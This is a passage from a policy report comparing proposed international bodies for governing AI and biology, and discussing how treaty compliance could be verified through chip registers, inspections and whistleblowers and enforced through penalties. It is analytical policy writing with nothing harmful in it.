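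NTI has also proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism to investigate outbreaks of unknown origin. WHO studies outbreaks as a health problem, and the UN Secretary-General can investigate an alleged attack. Neither arrangement fits well when an outbreak could be natural, accidental or caused by a weapon. NTI would place the mechanism in the Secretary-General's office so that an inquiry could begin without one government accusing another.

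A standing team could start investigating while samples were fresh and witnesses remembered events. It would still need the host government's permission to enter the country, and China's refusal to share information about Wuhan suggests how much its cooperation matters. The team would also do little to prevent accidents, though laboratories might be more careful if they expected a competent investigation.

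In 2020, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, proposed a larger body, an International Agency for Biological Safety, but governments have not created it. It would build on the BWC and be accountable to the UN Security Council, so any of the five permanent members might be able to block it. The BWC is also a poor basis for laboratory safety because it does not cover accidents.

An agency that inspected laboratories would not need to be very large. Visiting each of the 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in Muluneh's survey once every three years would take about 1,170 visits a year. If each team of four made 20 visits a year, the agency would need about 235 inspectors, fewer than half the staff of the chemical weapons agency. Cost is therefore a weaker objection than sovereignty, since governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to laboratories that sometimes do defence work.

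### One body for both fields

Wilson's 2013 proposal for an "Emerging Technologies Treaty" comes closest to a single authority for AI and biology. According to the Institute for Law and AI, a body of experts would decide whether there were "reasonable grounds for concern" about AI or other dangerous research. If so, governments would have to regulate the research or temporarily prohibit it.

The proposal's main attraction is that governments would not need a new treaty for every new danger. Experts could have considered mirror organisms as soon as scientists warned about them, and they could examine AI tools that design proteins without first deciding whether these belong to AI or biology. The proposal's weakness is its low bar for action. Much useful research can raise reasonable concerns, and few governments would let outside experts halt it on that basis.

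A combined body would also bring each field's political disputes into the other. Arguments over fermenter exports could hold up a rule on AI training, and rivalry over chips could delay help for a laboratory. The practical work also has little in common, since tracking chips and inspecting a BSL-3 laboratory require different specialists.

In 2023, António Guterres proposed a more modest "Emergency Platform" for major global shocks, including biological events and disruptions in cyberspace. It would be a set of procedures for bringing governments and agencies together in a crisis, with no permanent organisation and no role in preventing crises.

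The table compares the main designs. "Open" means that governments would still have to settle the point.

| Design | Members | Powers | Decisions | Funding | Gap it would close | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Experts whom governments approve | Assesses evidence | Usually consensus | Governments | Disagreement about the facts | Little access to company data |
| Certifying organisation | Countries with AI regulators | Certifies countries; members limit trade | Open | Open | Countries with loose rules | Weak against the United States |
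| AI inspectorate | Most countries | Inspects and audits developers | Board or supermajority | Members' dues, as at the IAEA | No outside inspection | Leading countries must open their own sites |
| Joint safety laboratory | Willing governments and companies | Research only | Open | Shared contributions | Too little safety research | Companies guard their models |
| MAGIC | Any country | Sole right to develop advanced AI | Open | Member countries | Race between laboratories | One institution holds great power |
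| Halt treaty | United States, China and any others | Bans large training runs and some research | Consensus of the Council | Council members | Routes to superintelligence | No political will |
| IBBIS | None; a foundation | Offers tools and standards | Its own board | Donors | DNA suppliers that do not screen | Voluntary |
| Joint Assessment Mechanism | UN members | Investigates outbreaks of unknown origin | Open | Open | No clear investigator | Needs the host's consent |
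| Agency for Biological Safety | Open | Open | Answers to the Security Council | Open | No agency for the BWC | Exposed to vetoes |
| Emerging Technologies Treaty | Countries that join | Experts can trigger rules or a temporary ban | Expert body | Open | Dangers that no treaty names | Low bar for stopping research |

### One central body or several

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of trade and environmental treaties to ask whether one body would govern AI better than a regime complex. Their best example of central authority is the World Trade Organization (WTO), which is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules.

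Separate bodies can also work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to use hydrofluorocarbons in place of the chemicals it banned. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, so they became a problem for the separate climate treaties. Governments did not agree to phase them down until 2016.

A single body also saves money. Poorer countries and campaign groups cannot send people to every meeting, and each new AI body competes for the same few technical experts.

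Large international institutions take a long time to build. Governments spent three years negotiating the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which then took another eight to enter into force. Trade talks among 19 countries in 1947 produced tariff cuts in eight months, but the round that began in 1986 involved 125 countries and took 91 months. Frontier AI models would change many times during a negotiation of that length.

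A central body gives lobbyists a single target. If they capture it, or if it fails to adapt, no other institution is ready to take over, and governments may be reluctant to try again. A scattered system is also at risk of capture, because powerful countries and companies can send people to every forum while weaker ones cannot.

A central body must also choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators kept the legal duties in the Paris Agreement on climate change light so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. With several bodies, a government can accept one limit and refuse another.

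Governments can move a dispute to whichever forum suits them. Rich countries shifted talks on intellectual property to the World Trade Organization over the objections of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also benefited from changing forums, leaving a slow one and winning a ban treaty. Delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention who are considering the 1925 Geneva Protocol hope to get around a slow forum in a similar way.

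Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be valuable, but that a bad one would be worse than fragmentation. They recommended watching whether existing institutions would coordinate and fill the gaps themselves. Six years later there are many more institutions, but none can inspect a developer. This counts against leaving the institutions to organise themselves, but it does not prove that a central body would have done better. As Cihon and colleagues say, the real problem may be geopolitical, and the same governments would have had to agree to a central body.

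Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that an international AI organisation begin with soft law and move gradually towards binding powers. They think binding powers would work best, but expect governments to resist giving up control at first. International trade rules developed in roughly this way, but the move from a loose agreement in 1947 to the WTO in 1995 took 48 years, and the Biological Weapons Convention has never gained inspectors.

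### The case against a new authority

Some critics think governments should use existing institutions. The Institute for Law and AI notes that governments increasingly prefer to extend existing rules or make nonbinding deals, and that people who propose new organisations often underestimate how much the world has changed since the older ones were founded. National rules can also influence companies abroad, and existing bodies could add AI to their work. These options are quicker, and mistakes are easier to undo.

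A more basic objection is that a world authority could wrongly forbid something valuable. Suppose 20 laboratories decide independently whether to run a good experiment, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it. The chance that all of them reject it is practically zero. A single authority with the same error rate would block it 5 percent of the time, and nobody could legally try it elsewhere. But if the experiment is harmful and each laboratory has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 64 percent, compared with 5 percent under a single authority. This effect is known as the unilateralist's curse. Central control therefore makes the most sense for projects that could do far more harm than good.

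An authority with the power to monitor chips and researchers could abuse it. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could use some features of their treaty for repression. They reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people at a private company could control superintelligence. That reply is strong for someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its makers could control it, but it does less to justify permanent powers if superintelligence is distant.

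These objections are stronger against MAGIC or a halt treaty than against an investigator or a certifier. A body that investigates outbreaks could reach a wrong conclusion without stopping anyone's work. Existing institutions also leave a gap that national laws cannot easily fill, because no government can independently review its own secret project.

### Access in return for restraint

Many developing countries want help and technology in return for accepting limits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent, because most countries agreed under it not to have nuclear weapons and were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are still arguing over a similar promise, and the pandemic agreement is held up by a dispute over exchanging virus samples for vaccines. In their submissions on AI to the UN's Global Dialogue, governments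 put help with skills and equipment first.

Countries without a frontier developer would lose little at first by promising not to train very large models, but they would give up the chance to train them later and might become more dependent on American or Chinese suppliers. Trager and colleagues warn that such countries will distrust an organisation that excludes them from decisions about a technology that affects everyone.

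The Frontier AI Collaborative is the most direct attempt at a bargain, because governments could reserve the model access it buys for countries that accept safety rules. It would resemble Gavi, a partnership that funds vaccination in poor countries. It could buy access in bulk, lower the price for poorer members and pay developers to support neglected languages.

Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would achieve much where people lack reliable internet, training or local companies that can adapt the models. A general-purpose model that helps a health ministry write software could also help someone carry out cyberattacks, so the Collaborative might have to withhold its best models from some of the countries it was meant to serve. MAGIC would avoid part of this problem by sharing scientific results, such as a new medicine, before sharing any general-purpose model.

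Poorer countries had to wait for COVID-19 vaccines, so they also have reason to ask for the benefits of an AI agreement before they sign it. Rich countries could make their offer more credible by paying for computing centres and training first, but they would be spending the money without knowing which countries would accept the agreement's limits.

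## How an international agreement could be checked and enforced

A government that accepts limits on AI or biology will want to know that its rivals are keeping to them. Inspectors could already count AI chips and visit large data centres, but the tools for confirming what the chips compute still need a lot of development. Biology has nothing as easy to count as chips. In both fields, punishing a violation would depend on a few powerful governments, and one of them might have committed it.

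### How nuclear inspectors account for material

The IAEA checks nuclear material roughly as an auditor checks a warehouse. The operator keeps a running account, and inspectors compare it with what they measure on site. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + increases − decreases − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 107 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. At a site that holds only whole fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count, the difference should be zero. A plant that handles powders and liquids rarely gets zero, because its measurements are imprecise. The expected error at a plutonium reprocessing plant is about 1 percent, so a plant that handled 800 kg would typically be off by about 8 kg.

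Eight kilograms of plutonium is also the IAEA's "significant quantity", the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a bomb could be made. The agency estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb parts, and plans its inspections accordingly. It estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

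In 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 countries. In 92 others, it could confirm this only for the material that governments had declared.

### Counting chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification for AI in the same way. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared computing matched the developer's description and followed the rules, and that nobody was doing large amounts of undeclared computing. A cheat would target the weaker check, so perfect monitoring of known data centres would achieve little if hidden ones were easy to build. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

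An AI chip is a separate object that a manufacturer can number, like a nuclear fuel assembly and unlike a powder. An international register could follow each chip from the factory to the scrapyard, and inspectors could check a random sample. New chips would be fairly easy to track because TSMC makes almost all of them and only three companies make the fast memory they need.

Chips already sold make an agreement harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect about a million to remain unaccounted for even after further tracing.

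Governments could try some of these checks on exported chips before a treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests touring data centres by video and asking owners to return chips at short notice, which they could not do if they had secretly resold them.

### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors would need to check how AI chips are used as well as where they are, because a chip can train a forbidden model without leaving its rack, unlike plutonium, which has to leave storage to be used in a bomb. This would require records of training runs, including the code, the data and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors could rerun randomly chosen parts of the training on chips that both sides trust and check whether the results roughly match the records. Sensors on the power supply could show whether the chips had done more computation than the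 developer declared.

A dishonest developer might be able to forge a record of training that never happened, and nobody has a complete set of tests for catching this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a whole cluster of chips. That would give inspectors evidence of what the cluster did, though they would still have to interpret it.

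Chips could also log their own activity and sign the logs, but researchers have repeatedly broken security features of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The other source of evidence is people who work on a project and report violations. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one did would be 94 percent. Here the unilateralist's curse would help inspectors. With a team of 20, the chance would be 18 percent, and a government could choose 20 loyal people and watch them closely. As AI systems do more of the research, there will also be fewer people who could report a violation.

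Rewards might encourage people to report violations of an agreement. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

| Check | Readiness | Main weakness |
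|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Feasible for new chips; no international register exists | Chips already sold |
| Data-centre visits | Ready | Many staff needed; little evidence of what chips compute |
| Rerunning parts of training | Needs better tests for forged records | Needs chips that both sides trust |
| Power sensors and data taps | Need development; some could fit existing chips | Imprecise, so small violations could go unnoticed |
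| Security features in chips | Early versions exist | Probably breakable |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready within about a year | Small, loyal teams |
| Satellites and spies | In use for other purposes | Small or disguised sites |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates data-centre inspections as deployable now. But it cites a judgement that the most demanding audits, which would involve testing samples of hardware and monitoring continuously for deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". In the meantime, inspectors could be based at data centres. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

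### Smaller sites and cheaper training

A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out in satellite pictures. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same type of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a shipping container.

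These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply. A military could therefore power a large secret site without using the public grid, although hiding the building and its staff would be harder.

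The strictest proposed limits are far too low to enforce by satellite. At full speed, 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft treaty to halt superintelligence, in about 12 days. Real training is less efficient, so it might take a month. A run of 10^26 operations would take the same site more than three years at full speed. But if the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, as the draft treaty's writers estimate, then two years from now the site could train a model as capable as today's 10^26-operation model in about four months at full speed.

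Research would be even harder to monitor. Scher cites a study which found that developers had worked out about half of the technical improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice.

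Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a given capability out of reach forever. They think checks could give governments time to study the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Limits on making chips could extend that time, but would place a considerable burden on everyone who uses chips for harmless purposes.

### Why germs are harder to count

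A laboratory can grow a large stock of microbes from one too small to notice, and can destroy it before inspectors arrive. A threshold like the "significant quantity" used in nuclear inspections would therefore be of little use in biology. Counting equipment would also help little, because the same fermenters are used for peaceful work.

In 1992 and 1993, government experts studied 21 ways of checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and concluded that a combination would work best. Several governments, including Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, also held trial inspections at vaccine plants and other sites during the 1990s. These governments generally found that inspectors could judge whether a site's work fitted its stated purpose, and that hosts could protect trade secrets by controlling what inspectors saw. But the hosts had volunteered and had nothing to hide,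 so the trials tested the burden on honest companies better than the chance of detecting a violation.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

The hardest real-world test of inspections came after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council sent the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. UNSCOM carried out more than 70 biological inspection missions, according to *Biological Inspections in Iraq* (Yang, 2014), an account by a Chinese microbiologist who served on one. Inspectors inventoried equipment at more than 80 sites, including milk and fruit juice factories.

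Visits alone did not prove that Iraq had a biological weapons programme. UNSCOM first visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main germ-weapons plant, in 1991, and officials there said it was for making animal feed. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* cites a former head of the weapons programme, who said he had been told to give a peaceful explanation but "the inspectors were not fooled". They still needed proof, and part of it came from comparing Iraq's imports with its civilian needs, the closest thing biology has to nuclear material accounting. Iraq had imported tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, and its hospitals could have used only a small fraction of it. Iraq admitted to an offensive programme in July 1995, after more than four years of denial.

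Inspectors also disagreed about what counted as suspicious. Yang describes freezers with mislabelled vials, which some colleagues took as a sign of deception. Inspectors who had worked in laboratories were better at recognising ordinary carelessness.

UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM, concluded that inspections had deterred Iraq from restarting banned work. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* notes that Iraq carried out banned missile work between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. An inspection body has an interest in saying that inspections work, but senior Iraqis said the same in interviews. UNMOVIC (2006) also reported high confidence that its import checks had kept dual-use goods out of weapons programmes.

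These results depended on powers that no ordinary treaty gives. UNSCOM could in principle go anywhere at any time, backed by the threat of force and sanctions. Iraq protested that the commission served American intelligence, and UNMOVIC acknowledges that its predecessor gave a strong impression of bias by relying on a few governments.

Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed. United Nations inspectors reported in 1999 that Iraq had secretly destroyed large quantities of weapons, so nobody could confirm how many had existed. Between November 2002 and mid-March 2003, inspectors made 750 visits to 550 sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. They found no stockpiles, but the United States and Britain invaded. Their own search found none either.

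### Four hundred laboratories and thirty data centres

Suppose a treaty covers 400 laboratories, one of which is breaking the rules, and inspectors visit 20 at random each year. The chance that they visit the violator is 5 percent in a year and 40 percent over ten years. If another treaty covers 30 large data centres, one of which is breaking the rules, and inspectors visit 15 at random each year, the chance is 50 percent in a year and 99.9 percent over ten years.

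Inspectors may miss a violation during a visit, and the violator may work at an unlisted site. The table shows how quickly the odds of detection fall.

| Assumption | Laboratories, one year | Laboratories, ten years | Data centres, one year | Data centres, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every visit to the violator succeeds | 5% | 40% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Half of such visits succeed | 2.5% | 22% | 25% | 94% |
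| Half succeed, and there is a 50% chance that the violator's site is undeclared | 1.3% | 11% | 12.5% | 47% |

Ten years is also far too long for AI. During a four-month training run, inspectors would visit about five of the 30 data centres, so they would have a 17 percent chance of visiting the right one while the run was under way. They could detect more runs if data centres had to keep tamper-proof records, because a visit in December could then expose a run that ended in June.

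In biology, better information would help more than extra visits. If intelligence or purchase records narrowed the search to 40 laboratories, the same 20 visits a year would have a 50 percent chance of reaching the violator. False alarms are also a problem. Without a narrower search, inspectors who wrongly accused 5 percent of the honest laboratories they visited would make about one false accusation a year and find the real violator at most once in 20 years on average.

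A government that suspected a violation at a particular site could demand an inspection there. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request such a "challenge inspection" at short notice, and the inspected state cannot refuse. No member has used this right. Governments may fear that an inspection would find nothing and embarrass them, or that the accused state would demand one in return.

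### When cheating stops paying

As with fines for companies, a penalty deters a government that weighs only costs and benefits if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from cheating. If cheating is worth $10 billion and the chance of detection is 5 percent, the penalty must exceed $200 billion. If there is only a 50 percent chance that other countries will impose the penalty after detecting the cheating, it must exceed $400 billion.

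Penalties work best against a state that wants money or prestige. A government that thinks a lead in AI will decide the balance of power may value that lead so highly that no realistic penalty would deter it. Other countries would then have to stop its project before it succeeded.

Governments have used four kinds of penalty that could apply here.

**Market access.** In April 2015 the EU warned Thailand that it might ban Thai fish because of illegal fishing. Thailand rewrote its fisheries law and tightened its monitoring of boats, and the EU withdrew the warning in January 2019. The threat worked because Thailand wanted to sell to Europe. A similar threat would have less effect on a secret military project because it has no products to export.

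**Chip supply.** In April 2018 the United States barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. After President Trump intervened, the company paid a $1 billion penalty and replaced its leadership, and the ban ended in July. Few penalties work so quickly, but this one may weaken with repeated use. The growth of China's own chip industry suggests as much. The United States and its allies also control most of the chip supply, so they could not credibly use this penalty against an American violation.

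**Research funding.** In 2023 the US health department barred the Wuhan Institute of Virology from federal funding for ten years because it had not handed over requested records. In January 2025 the department barred EcoHealth Alliance for five years. EcoHealth had much more to lose because it depended heavily on federal grants, whereas the Chinese government funds the Wuhan institute.

**Security Council action.** After the IAEA reported Iran for breaking nuclear rules, the Council passed six resolutions between 2006 and 2010 (*NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026), several of which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and admit more inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the agreement weakened because the United States left it in 2018. Penalties can become less effective if the country imposing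 them does not keep its own commitments.

### The veto

Russia used its position on the Security Council to shield Syria from stronger penalties for its use of chemical weapons. The chemical weapons agency could only suspend some of Syria's membership rights. Wasil writes that the agency opened no official investigation when the United States accused Russia itself of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. An AI agreement would face the same problem from the start, because both leading AI powers hold vetoes on the Council.

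The 2015 agreement with Iran included a "snapback" procedure to get around the Security Council veto. If a party complained of a serious violation, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Because that vote could be vetoed, a single permanent member could ensure that the sanctions returned, and none could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025. The *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA's board treats the old resolutions as back in force, but Russia and China reject this.

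An AI treaty could copy the idea by agreeing on automatic penalties in advance. For example, members could agree that chip shipments to a country stop 30 days after inspectors report that it has refused them entry. The permanent members would still have to agree to be bound by such a clause, and a powerful country could ignore it later. The most credible penalty against the United States or China is probably that the other would also stop complying. That threat could deter both, but carrying it out would end the agreement.

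### Whether early warning is enough

Supporters of arms control often argue that checks don't need to catch every violation. Paul Nitze, an American negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if it detected a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and keep the violator from benefiting. By this standard, governments could tolerate a few hidden chips, because a small cluster would take years to do what a large one does in months, but they would need to find a large secret site before its training run ended.

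Critics doubt that the warning would come in time, even in the nuclear field. The IAEA's targets began as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than the agency's significant quantity. Some material could also be converted for use in a bomb before inspectors noticed it was missing.

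Inspectors lost access to nuclear sites in Iran after Israel and the United States attacked some of them in June 2025. The IAEA then reminded Iran that the agency aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month (IAEA, 2025). In November, inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites but still did not have full access (IAEA, 2025). In March 2026, the agency's head addressed its board about new military strikes (IAEA, 2026). Other governments had years of warning about Iran's programme but still disagreed about how to respond.

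Early warning is least useful against laboratory accidents. A weapons programme needs time to produce and test its weapons, but a virus can escape on the first day of an experiment. An agreement on dangerous research would therefore have to require a review of each project before it began, as WHO does for smallpox research.

With AI, inspectors would have more time, at least while training takes months, and their response would be easy to reverse. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors who find something unclear first ask for an explanation, then look more closely, and if necessary demand a temporary pause at the data centre. If the alarm proved false, the owner could resume training from the last saved copy, having lost a few days or weeks of work. Once training had finished, however, someone could copy the model to another country in hours, and shutting down the data centre would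 no longer contain it.
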